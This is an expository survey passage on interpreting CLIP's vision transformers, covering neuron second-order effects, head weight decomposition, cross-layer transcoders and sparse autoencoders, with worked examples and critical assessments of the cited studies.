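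Gandelsman and colleagues treat layer normalisation much as they did for direct effects. σ depends on the image, but dividing by it only changes the length of each term, so the division can go into the first bracket. Most of the remaining shift terms are constants, which cancel in mean-ablation.

The formula for the second-order effect holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the normal run. It therefore leaves out any influence the neuron has on those weights, which later heads compute from states that include the neuron's output. It also leaves out any influence on the activations of neurons in later layers.

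### Results in ViT-B/32

To find out which layers matter, Gandelsman and colleagues took one layer at a time and replaced the second-order effects of all its neurons with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. They measured zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. These layers come just before the attention blocks with the largest direct effects, in layers 9 to 11, so the neurons' output can pass through influential heads nearby. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

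The researchers conclude that a neuron's second-order effect is significant for less than 2% of images. For every neuron, they ranked the images by the length of φ. Replacing φ with its average for all but the top-ranked images hardly changed accuracy, while replacing it for only the top 100 images caused a significant drop. They did this for all the neurons in a layer at once, so the test supports the conclusion for the layer as a whole, and individual neurons could be exceptions.

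One direction per neuron also preserves most of what classification needs. Gandelsman and colleagues computed the first principal component of each neuron's largest effects and approximated φ as

φ ≈ x r + b

where r is this component, x a number that depends on the image, and b the neuron's average effect. Accuracy barely changed when they used the approximation for every neuron in a layer. At layer 9, however, the first component explained only 48.2% of the variance, so more than half of the variation lies in other directions. This remainder seems to matter little for telling the ImageNet classes apart, but it could matter for other tasks.

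For the indirect effect at layer 9, the first component explained just 11.0%. Mean-ablating the second-order effects of layer 9 left an accuracy of 29.6%, while ordinary mean-ablation of the same neurons left 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. Both tests covered the whole layer, so any compensation must come from other layers.

The gap of 22.7 points reflects more than self-repair, though, because ordinary ablation also changes the attention weights and the later MLP blocks, and these changes can move the prediction either way. Ordinary ablation shows how well CLIP works without the neurons. The second-order measure subtracts one set of paths from the output of a normal run, which could never happen in a running network. It is therefore better for estimating what a neuron contributes through the heads, but ordinary ablation is better for testing whether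 CLIP needs that neuron.

### Describing neurons with text

Because r lies in the joint space, Gandelsman and colleagues could write it as a weighted sum of a few text vectors. They used orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one text at a time and refits the weights after each step. The texts came from either the most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. The table lists some of the top texts for three neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32, all with positive weights.

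| Neuron | Image descriptions | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Picture with falling snowflakes", "Photograph taken during a holiday service" | "snowy", "frost", "closings", "advent" |
| 2137 | "Photo with a lime garnish", "Close-up photo of a melting popsicle" | "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour", "cosmopolitan" |
| 2914 | "Photo that features a stretch limousine", "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" | "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus", "cabriolet" |

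Neuron 2914 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. The images with its largest effects include both cars and boats. Neuron 4 is a milder case because its concepts, which include snow, school closings and Advent, often occur together. The top 50 images for these neurons also show concepts missing from the first four descriptions.

With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstructed directions gave nearly the original accuracy. This is weak support for the short lists in the table, because the joint space of ViT-B/32 has only 512 dimensions, and 128 texts chosen from tens of thousands can approximate many vectors, whatever they represent. The signs for neuron 974 also differ between its two lists. In the list of words, "races" has a positive weight and "dolphin" a negative one, while in the list of descriptions, a photograph of a race has a negative weight and a hammerhead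 shark a positive one. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the two lists may describe the same axis in opposite directions.

Gandelsman and colleagues ran a stronger test of the lists by using them to predict CLIP's mistakes. They chose pairs of classes from the CIFAR-10 dataset and picked the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the difference between the two classes' text vectors. They then collected the words from these neurons' lists that pushed most towards the wrong class. A language model worked the words into descriptions of the correct object, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. The table shows how many of 100 pictures CLIP misclassified, averaged over three repetitions. One comparison skipped the neurons and used words whose text vectors directly matched the class difference.

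| Object, and the wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog, deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird, frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship, truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship, automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order lists did best for every pair, although the advantage for birds and frogs was within the variation between repetitions. Most pictures still did not fool CLIP, so the overlaps between concepts are real but usually too weak to change its answer.

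The neurons' activation maps also show where objects are in an image. Averaging the maps of the 200 neurons that best matched a class name gave an mIoU of 59.0 on ImageNet-segmentation, compared with 58.1 for the patch contributions of the same model.

### Separating a neuron's output by head

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, tested whether a neuron becomes easier to interpret when one looks at its path through each head separately. They studied CLIP's convolutional encoders, mainly RN50x16. In these models a non-linear function follows every residual addition, so the output is not a sum of contributions from all layers. Only the last step, an attention layer that pools the image positions into one vector, allows an exact split. For neuron n and head h, the contribution is

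r(n, h) = (Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ) · W(n, h)

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, and W(n, h) is the row of the head's matrix that belongs to this neuron.

Bu and Gandelsman approximated the contributions with principal components and measured accuracy on ImageNet. One direction per neuron–head pair gave 70.7%, the same as the intact model. One direction per neuron gave 66.9%, and four gave 70.0%. The match for pairs follows from the formula, because the image changes only the number in brackets, not W(n, h). The result for neurons is more informative because it shows that different heads send the same neuron's output in different directions.

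Relatively few pairs account for most of the model's accuracy. Keeping the 20% with the largest contributions and replacing the rest with their averages reduced accuracy by about 5%. When Bu and Gandelsman kept only the top 10%, accuracy was almost 38 points higher with pairs than with whole neurons.

Some neuron-head pairs represent a narrower version of their neuron's concept. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its path through head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. The text description for this pair starts with "butterfly" and has no word for clothing, so the difference appears only in the example images. Bu and Gandelsman examined only six neurons closely, using ChatGPT to suggest which pairs to inspect. Many pairs remain polysemantic, so splitting neurons by head does not generally isolate single concepts. Learned dictionaries are another approach to this problem.

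### Reading concepts from a head's weights

The fixed part of the second-order effect depends on the heads' matrices, and these can be studied without running the model. Gentile and colleagues did this with SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which they applied to the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. For each head, they multiply the value and output matrices together and split the product by singular value decomposition. The head's effect on a token's state x is then

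W x = Σⱼ σⱼ (uⱼ · x) vⱼ

The head measures how much of the reading direction uⱼ the state contains, multiplies the result by the singular value σⱼ, and writes that amount of the writing direction vⱼ. Each head has 64 such pairs of directions, so the four layers have 4,096 in total.

To name a direction, Gentile and colleagues map it into the joint space and express it as a sum of concept vectors with positive weights. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million words and phrases. Their algorithm, COMP, adds one concept at a time and scores each candidate by

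fit to the part still unexplained + λ · average similarity to the concepts already chosen

The second term favours lists with one theme, so COMP may leave out a second, unrelated concept. A coherent list therefore does not prove that a direction is monosemantic. Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, which is true of the decomposition, but the naming step subtracts the average vector of the images in CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs.

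These descriptions are more specific than TEXTSPAN's labels for whole heads. In head 8 of layer 23, the five strongest pairs all concern colours. One reads orange and writes purple, and another reads yellow and writes blue. Head 0 of the same layer has separate writing directions for leather, steel and paper. Each description covers only one end of its axis. Reversing the signs of both uⱼ and vⱼ leaves the head unchanged, but because COMP allows only positive weights, the reversed vectors could receive very different descriptions.

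Gentile and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Reconstruction.** They rebuilt each direction from its concepts and compared it with the original. COMP was more accurate than simply taking the nearest concepts, and a language model rated its lists as more coherent than those of a standard matching pursuit. Even 50 concepts did not reproduce every direction. Using the rebuilt directions throughout layer 23 hardly changed zero-shot accuracy, but the match was worse in layers 20 to 22.
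- **Matching images.** For each direction, they retrieved the images from CC12M whose class-token state at that layer was most similar to it. A vision-language model judged that these images fitted SITH's descriptions better than TEXTSPAN's fitted theirs.
- **Editing.** A language model picked out the directions whose concepts had to do with backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set their singular values to zero. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures that place birds in front of unsuitable backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%.

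The editing result is the best evidence because it changes the running model and has a control. Removing the same number of random directions lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1%, while removing the whole heads that TEXTSPAN had identified raised it to 68.0%. Removing whole heads therefore gives most of the benefit, and the finer selection adds a smaller gain. Edits against violent and sexual content had a much smaller effect. When the query was an unsafe image, the matching safe text appeared in the first ten results in 40.4% of searches, up from 38.9%.

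A head's weights determine what it can read and write for any input, including images of concepts that are rare or absent in a test dataset. They don't show whether real images produce states along a reading direction, or whether the head attends to the right tokens when they do, so a direction with a large singular value may rarely be used. Activations show how the head behaved on a given set of images, but a label based on them can be misleading if the set lacks the concept the head responds to.

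Weights also make it easy to compare two versions of a model. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to classify flowers, pets or birds and found that the heads' writing directions barely changed. When they decomposed the difference between the old and new weights, most of the resulting directions had descriptions related to the new task.

### Replacing MLP blocks with sparse features

Neither SITH nor the second-order effect explains what an MLP block computes from its input. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a substitute for the MLP blocks of CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. At each layer, a cross-layer transcoder turns the input of the MLP block into a long vector z of features, of which only a few are active. It then predicts the output of the MLP block in layer j from the features of that layer and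 all earlier ones:

ŷⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢ D(i, j), for all i ≤ j

where D(i, j) is a learned matrix. With ViT-B/32's stream width of 768, each layer has 12,288 features, and in one version at most 128 of them are active per token. The attention blocks stay as they are.

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained the transcoders on three image datasets. Averaged over layers, the cosine similarity between predicted and real MLP outputs was between 0.92 and 0.97. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, the predictions were worst around layers 7 to 9, where they explained about 86% of the variance. These layers overlap with those whose neurons have the largest second-order effects on ImageNet.

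They then ran CLIP with the transcoder's predictions in place of the real MLP outputs, so that errors could build up from layer to layer. The table shows the zero-shot accuracy (%) of ViT-B/32 for the version with 128 active features. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Layers replaced | Tokens | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.65 | 80.42 |
| 0 to 11 | Class token only | 61.74 | 80.86 |
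| 7 to 11 | All | 62.08 | 80.44 |
| 3 to 11 | All | 54.84 | 75.36 |
| 0 to 11 | All | 51.12 | 68.90 |

The substitute works well in late layers but loses a lot of accuracy when it also processes patches in early layers. ViT-B/16 was more robust. Replacing everything lowered its ImageNet-100 accuracy only from 84.34% to 83.12% with the best of three ways of limiting the active features.

The class token alone is a fairly easy test for the transcoder. In the OpenCLIP models, replacing all MLP direct effects, which come only from the class token, with constants reduced accuracy only slightly. A comparison with constant outputs would show how much the features add, but Chatzoudis and colleagues compare the transcoder only with simpler transcoders that use each layer's own features. The simpler transcoders did about as well, and slightly better when they replaced all layers for all tokens.

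Accuracy can also stay the same while individual predictions change. On CIFAR-100, replacing the class token's MLP outputs with the transcoder's in all layers of ViT-B/32 left accuracy almost unchanged but changed the predicted label for 10.4% of images. Replacing the patch tokens' outputs in layers 7 to 11 changed 15.0% of labels with no loss of accuracy. In both cases, new correct answers offset new errors. A researcher should therefore check that CLIP predicts the same label with the replaced outputs before using the transcoder to explain its prediction for an image.

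The cross-layer version also estimates how much each earlier layer contributes to a given MLP output. For patch tokens, most of the prediction came from features of the same layer, while for the class token it came from many layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested these estimates on the last MLP block. On ImageNet-100, leaving out the layer with the highest score reduced accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four layers gave 80.56%. On COCO, leaving out the top layer led to a drop of only 0.28 points.

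These tests show which terms the transcoder's prediction depends on. The real MLP block in layer 11 receives only the state at that layer, and features from layer 3 may help predict its output simply because the same information is still in the stream. Tracing the information's actual route through the model would also require modeling the attention blocks, which Chatzoudis and colleagues leave to future work.

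## Sparse autoencoders and what they find in the stream

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) decomposes the state of the residual stream, regardless of which blocks wrote to it, whereas a transcoder replaces an MLP block. Researchers call the directions in the SAE's dictionary "features" and hope that each one corresponds to a single concept.

### Why there may be more concepts than coordinates

A stream state in ViT-B/32 has 768 coordinates, but photographs show far more than 768 kinds of objects, materials, colours and places. If each kind needed a direction at right angles to all the others, the stream could represent at most 768 of them. Superposition would let it represent more by allowing the directions to overlap.

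A high-dimensional space can hold many directions that overlap only slightly. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.036, so a reading of one concept picks up about 4% of another's strength. If 20 other concepts are present at the same strength, their interference partly cancels and totals about 0.036 × √20 = 0.16 of the signal. With 700 others, it would reach 0.95. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at a time, and SAEs rely on the same assumption.

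The usual evidence for superposition is that single units are polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes stream coordinates in CLIP that respond to things as different as cellphones and rulers. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because coordinates would also mix concepts if there were fewer than 768 concepts and their directions did not line up with the coordinates.

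### Training and a small example

An SAE has an encoder, which computes one activation per feature, and a decoder, which adds up the features:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ + b

Here x is the stream state, fⱼ the activation of feature j, dⱼ its direction and x̂ the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero. To train the SAE, researchers run many images through the frozen CLIP model, collect the states, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise

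‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases the loss as feature activations grow. Training uses no labels, so any match between features and human concepts has to be learned from the CLIP activations alone.

Suppose the stream had two dimensions and the dictionary had three directions of length 1: "fur" (1, 0), "grass" (0.6, 0.8) and "water" (−0.6, 0.8). The state (3, 4) equals 5 × grass, but it also equals 6 × fur + 5 × water. Both reconstructions are exact, so the first term is zero either way. The activations add up to 5 for grass alone and 11 for fur and water, so the L1 penalty is lower for grass alone.

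The penalty also makes the activation of every active feature too small, an effect called feature shrinkage. For example, with λ = 1 and an activation a for grass, the loss is (5 − a)² + a, which is smallest at a = 4.5 instead of 5.

A TopK SAE avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K highest activations for each state. If the encoder takes the dot product of (3, 4) with each direction, the values are 3 for fur, 5 for grass and 1.4 for the third direction. With K = 1, only grass remains, and the reconstruction is exact. If a picture of a dog on grass has the state 2 × fur + 5 × grass = (5, 4), the values are 5, 6.2 and 0.2, so the SAE again keeps only grass and drops fur, although the state contains both.

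Setting K = 2 keeps both features, but their activations are too large because each direction also picks up part of the other, so the encoder needs its own weights. Reading fur with (1, −0.75) and grass with (0, 1.25) gives the correct values of 2 and 5. However, the grass vector responds just as strongly to water. Because the direction for grass lies between those for fur and water, no reading vector can respond to grass and ignore both of the others.

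BatchTopK still requires the researcher to choose K, but it lets the number of active features vary between states. For a batch of n states, it keeps the n × K highest activations overall, so a crowded scene can use more features than a plain sky.

### Hierarchical dictionaries

Training an SAE for sparsity can leave a general feature inactive on some inputs it should cover. Suppose the state for a Dalmatian is the sum of a "dog" direction and a "spots" direction, at right angles and both of length 1. Two separate features need activations that add up to 2, while a single "Dalmatian" feature along the sum needs only √2 ≈ 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours the single feature, and the "dog" feature stays at zero for Dalmatians. Researchers call this feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025) reproduced it with 20-dimensional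 artificial data. In an ordinary SAE, the general features were inactive whenever their more specific versions were active.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, adds up several reconstruction errors:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂₁:ₘ‖²

where x̂₁:ₘ uses only the first m features. Pach and colleagues used the first 6.25%, 18.75% and 43.75% of the dictionary and then all of it. The smallest group has to reconstruct a Dalmatian without specialised features, which gives "dog" a reason to be active.

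*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) applies this design to CLIP to address the shrinkage caused by L1 and the rigidity of TopK. But the nested loss can be combined with either L1 or TopK, so nesting alone does not remove the shrinkage.

### Stream states or final image vectors

SAEs for CLIP differ in which vectors they reconstruct. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) trains them on the residual stream at every layer, using ImageNet for general dictionaries and datasets of faces and birds for specialised ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi et al., 2025) uses all the tokens from one late layer. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) uses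 only the final vectors of images and texts.

| Study | Model | Vectors reconstructed | Features | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | Stream states at every layer | 49,152 | L1 or TopK |
| Lim and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | All tokens after layer 11 of 12 | 49,152 | L1 |
| Pach and colleagues | ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | Class token after layer 11, 17, 22 or 23, or final image vector | 1 to 64 times the input width | BatchTopK, nested or not |
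| Papadimitriou and colleagues | CLIP and three other models | Final image and text vectors | 4,096 in the test of stability | BatchTopK |

The figure of 49,152 is 64 times the stream width of 768.

A dictionary trained on the final image vector has features in the joint image-text space, so researchers can compare each feature directly with text. No layers follow this vector, so changing a feature alters the similarity scores predictably. But each image has only one such vector, and it doesn't record where in the image a concept appears.

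A dictionary trained on the residual stream can give feature activations for each patch and reveal information that CLIP's final projection discards. To find out how one of its features affects CLIP's answer, the researcher has to run the remaining layers. A dictionary trained on the final embedding differs in these respects, so findings about one kind of dictionary, such as how many features are stable, need to be tested separately on the other.

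### How features get their names

Training produces numbered features without names, so Lim and colleagues look at each feature's reference images, which are the images where it is active in the most patches. They also compute an entropy over ImageNet classes, which is 0 if all the reference images belong to one class. The reference images of low-entropy features often shared a specific object, and those of higher-entropy features often shared a style. Many high-entropy features that were rarely and weakly active had no recognisable theme.

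Ranking by patch count places a feature that is weakly active across a whole background above one that is very strongly active on a single patch. Small objects may therefore be missing from the reference images.

A feature's top images can suggest the wrong label even when they share a clear subject. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in layer 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/32 whose top images nearly all contain spiders. Existing methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but generated pictures of spiders hardly activated it. One of its top images showed a web without a spider, and "spider web" was a much better label.

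Their remedy is to pair each top image with a similar image on which the feature is only weakly active. If p and q are the unit-length CLIP vectors of the two images, the method computes

p − γ (p · q) q

With γ = 1, this removes the component of p along q. The method averages the results over 30 pairs, giving more weight to images with stronger activations, and chooses the label whose text vector fits best.

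To test a label, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from it and divided the feature's average activation on them by its highest activation on real images. This ratio was higher with their method than with SemanticLens, which they extended. It rose from 50.4% to 57.2% for TopK features and from 29.0% to 34.7% for features trained with L1. The test covered the 200 most active features of each SAE, so the ratio could differ for rarer ones.

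The subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the paired images showed other animals in the same habitat. The method removed what the animals had in common and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it recovered "African elephant".

The best labelling method also depends on the measure of success. Bouanani and colleagues correlated features' activations with a second model's estimate of how well the label described each image. On this measure, a method that fits the whole range of activations did better than their own. Their method was better at finding labels that activate a feature strongly. A label can therefore accurately describe the images that activate a feature most strongly but poorly describe the many that activate it weakly.

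### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Another way to interpret a feature is to mark the patches where it is active. But attention mixes information between patches, so the cause of an activation may be elsewhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, looked for these causes in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on patches at each layer. For a given activation, they worked backwards through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to estimate how much each input patch contributed.

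One feature, labelled "Despair", activates on pictures that show both spilled pills and a frowning face. In one example, it activated most strongly on a patch of floor, while the estimate pointed to the pills. Someone who looked only at the activation map might have concluded that the feature responds to floors.

Han and colleagues checked the estimated patch contributions by starting with a blank image and adding patches in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ordered patches by estimated contribution than by the activation map. This advantage held across layers, and was smaller for features whose activations were already in the right place. The test provides causal evidence because it changes the input, although mostly blank images are unlike anything in CLIP's training data.

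The researchers also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those that activated in a different place from their cause. Before layer 9, only features on the class token did this. The share peaked at about 14%, in layer 22. Activation maps are therefore a reasonable first guess at what causes most of these features, even late in the network, which fits the good segmentation results that Gandelsman and colleagues got from patch contributions.

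The 14% figure may not hold for the whole dictionary, because the first features of a Matryoshka SAE tend to be more general than the rest. They belong to the smallest group, which has to reconstruct the state by itself. A random sample of features would give a better estimate.

Neither activation maps nor causal maps show whether CLIP uses the feature afterwards. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) both stress that showing this requires an intervention.

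### Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

Inspecting images by hand is impractical for tens of thousands of features, so Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score. They take a large set of images and scale a feature's activations so that they run from 0 to 1. A second image encoder, DINOv2, provides the cosine similarity s(n, m) of every pair of images. With ã(n) for the scaled activation on image n, the score is

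MS = Σ ã(n) ã(m) s(n, m) / Σ ã(n) ã(m), over all pairs n < m

Suppose a feature has scaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three images. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, while the third has a similarity of 0.2 to the first and 0.1 to the second. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, which gives a score of 0.748 / 0.98 = 0.76. A plain average of the similarities would be 0.4.

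Seventy-one people took part in a study of 1,000 questions, each answered three times. For each question, they saw the top images of two units and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6%, little better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and reached 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is therefore useful for comparing features whose scores differ widely, but not for ranking features that are nearly equal.

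The table shows the score of the best unit for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. The number after × is the size of the dictionary relative to the input.

| Vector | SAE | No SAE | ×1 | ×8 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token, layer 11 | BatchTopK | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Class token, layer 11 | Matryoshka | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Class token, layer 22 | BatchTopK | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
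| Class token, layer 22 | Matryoshka | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Final image vector | BatchTopK | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Final image vector | Matryoshka | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The maximum score describes only one feature, and at ×64 a feature active on just two nearly identical images would score close to 1. The comparison across all units is more informative. At ×1, where the SAE has no extra dimensions, about 90% of its features for the final image vector still scored higher than the original coordinates. The nested SAEs had higher best scores in most settings, but their R², the share of variance the reconstruction explains, was two or three points lower.

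Part of the difference between SAE features and the stream's original coordinates comes from how the score is calculated. Most SAE features are exactly 0 for most images, so only the few images that activate a feature affect its score. A stream coordinate takes positive and negative values, and after rescaling, most images have values somewhere in the middle. Almost every pair of images then affects the score, which approaches the average similarity of random images. This would explain why even the best coordinate reaches only 0.01. Comparing SAEs with each other avoids this problem, as would comparing them with random directions after setting all but each direction's highest activations to zero.

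The improvement also appears in WebSSL, an image encoder trained without captions, whose best score rose from 0.01 to 0.79 with a Matryoshka SAE at ×1. Training on text may affect which concepts CLIP represents, but it doesn't seem necessary for SAEs to find coherent features. Pach and colleagues also used CLIP features to steer LLaVA, a language model that takes CLIP's output as input.

### PatchSAE and what changes when CLIP is adapted

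Lim and colleagues call their sparse autoencoder PatchSAE because it gives every feature an activation on every image patch. In two photographs of hens in different styles, one feature was active on the hen in both, while features for yellow colour and netting were each active in only one. Another feature responded to the word "MILK" in an image.

To test whether the features affect CLIP's classifications, they replaced the output of layer 11 with the SAE's reconstruction and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 68.25% for the original model, 64.82% with all the features, and 0.1% with none, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Removing the features most often active for each class lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random features had little effect until the number became large.

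The random control shows that a small, identifiable part of the dictionary carries much of the information about a class. The reverse test, which keeps only the top features of a class, is weaker evidence because applying a mask made from hen features to pictures of hens already steers the model towards the correct answer.

The researchers used PatchSAE to study MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a task by adding trainable tokens to both encoders while leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. To find out whether the adapted model recognises new concepts or uses the same ones differently, they compared the features most active for each class before and after adaptation on 11 datasets. The table gives the average number of features per class and the accuracy (%) on the classes used for training.

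| Dataset | Active in both | Only before | Only after | CLIP | MaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32 | 88.07 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 66.56 | 81.13 |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12 | 75.17 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61 | 73.07 |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.88 | 73.80 |

Accuracy on flowers rose by nearly 32 points with almost no change in the active features. Lim and colleagues conclude that MaPLe mostly links existing concepts to the right classes, with EuroSAT as the clearest exception. Results on classes MaPLe had not seen in training fit this explanation. Accuracy on unseen flower classes fell slightly, from 69.26% to 68.41%, though it should have risen if CLIP had become better at perceiving flowers in general.

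However, the design makes new concepts hard to detect. Lim and colleagues trained the dictionary on the unadapted model, so a direction that appears only after adaptation has no feature of its own and may end up in the reconstruction error. They found that masking features also affects the adapted model, so the old dictionary still captures useful information. Training a second dictionary on MaPLe's states and looking for features without a counterpart in the first would test the conclusion more directly.

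### Whether the same features return in another run

If a feature corresponds to something in CLIP, a second SAE with different random starting weights should find it again. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this by pairing the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, and they call that maximum "stability".

Researchers trained five SAEs on the final vectors of SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. Stability, which measures how well features match between runs, was only 0.16 across all 4,096 features. It rose to 0.92 when they compared only the 512 most used features of each run, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Features for frequent concepts such as "red" or "two women" reappeared across runs, while those for rare concepts such as yaks often did not. A rare feature can still be meaningful, and its absence from an SAE's dictionary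 doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

These figures are not for CLIP. For CLIP, Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of images to texts in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5. The most used features stayed in similar regions of a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, and the rest shifted with the mixture. This is consistent with the result for SigLIP2, but comparing positions on such a map is less precise than matching features one by one.

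The study also found that nearly all the features it extracted from CLIP and the other models are active mainly for images or mainly for texts, but many of their directions are almost at right angles to the direction that separates images from texts. The SAE's cut-off can explain this, which means that the apparent split between image and text features is partly a property of the SAE. Suppose a feature needs a value of 3 to survive the BatchTopK selection. If pictures of surfboards typically reach 3.1 and captions about surfboards 2.9, the feature will look purely visual even though both contain nearly the same amount of its direction.

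### Concepts found in noise

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs without natural images. They ran 1.3 million images of random pixel noise through OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and trained an SAE on the stream states at each of the 12 layers. Then they ran 50,000 ImageNet pictures through CLIP and looked for the ones that activated each feature most.

Many features had coherent top images. At layer 6, one was active for furry dogs and another for cheeseburgers and similar food. Layer 9 had features for snow-covered scenes and for bookshelves. Suresh and colleagues counted a feature as interpretable if the labels of its top 16 images had an average cosine similarity above 0.75 in CLIP's text space, and a very large share of the features passed. They conclude that CLIP imposes learned concepts on inputs that have no content.

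The dictionary cannot have learned these concepts from pictures. But the top images are natural pictures, which CLIP already groups by subject, so even a random direction might rank similar ones together. Running the same test on random directions from each layer would show how much the states produced by noise contribute. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that CLIP's text vectors are closer to one another than to image vectors, so it is also hard to judge how strict a threshold of 0.75 is without knowing how similar unrelated labels typically are.

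A second test gives better evidence that the directions affect CLIP's output. Suresh and colleagues added a feature's direction to the stream for 32 images on which the feature was not active. A feature passed only if the predicted label changed to the feature's own label for all 32 images. Some features passed, mostly in the early and middle layers. Their directions have a specific effect on CLIP's output, but the test does not show that CLIP represents a cheeseburger whenever it processes noise.

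Two SAEs trained on noise with different starting weights shared about 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% in the middle of the network (layers 5 and 6), and 25% in deeper layers.

In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on ordinary ImageNet pictures, then cut test pictures into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and shuffled the squares. The average number of active features at layer 6 rose from 966 to 1,004. They interpret the increase as a sign that CLIP uses more concepts when an input is ambiguous. The rise is only about 4%, and in seven of the 12 layers the number changed by less than one. The SAE had also never been trained on shuffled pictures, so the increase may come from the SAE needing more features to reconstruct unfamiliar states, instead of from CLIP.

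The number of active features at layer 6 predicted whether CLIP would misclassify an unshuffled image, with an AUC of 64.8%, where 50% is chance.

### Reconstruction error and unused features

The ImageNet dictionaries in that study explain 99% of the variance at every layer, but reconstruction quality is informative only together with the number of active features. A state has 768 numbers, and 769 suitable directions can reconstruct any state exactly, even without negative activations. The SAE at layer 6 used 966 features per token, which makes its accurate reconstruction less impressive. Its penalty weight λ was 10⁻⁸, and at layer 11 it was only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so there was little pressure to use fewer features. Pach and colleagues, by contrast, allowed an average of 20, which makes each feature easier to interpret than if it were one of a thousand in a sum.

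A small error can still affect CLIP's answers. PatchSAE's reconstruction cost 3.4 points of accuracy before anyone had changed a feature. Joseph and colleagues therefore write each state as

x = x̂ + ε(x)

where ε(x) is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If a researcher edits x̂ and adds ε(x) back, any change in the output comes from the edit alone. The remedy has a cost, because ε(x) may contain concepts that the dictionary lacks, or the part of a concept that its feature does not capture. Setting a "dog" feature to zero then leaves some information about dogs in the stream.

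Some features, called dead features, are never active on any input. In the ImageNet dictionaries of Suresh and colleagues, all the features were in use at six layers, but only 45% were in use at layer 2 and 56% at layer 12. A dictionary's nominal size can therefore overstate how many concepts it contains.

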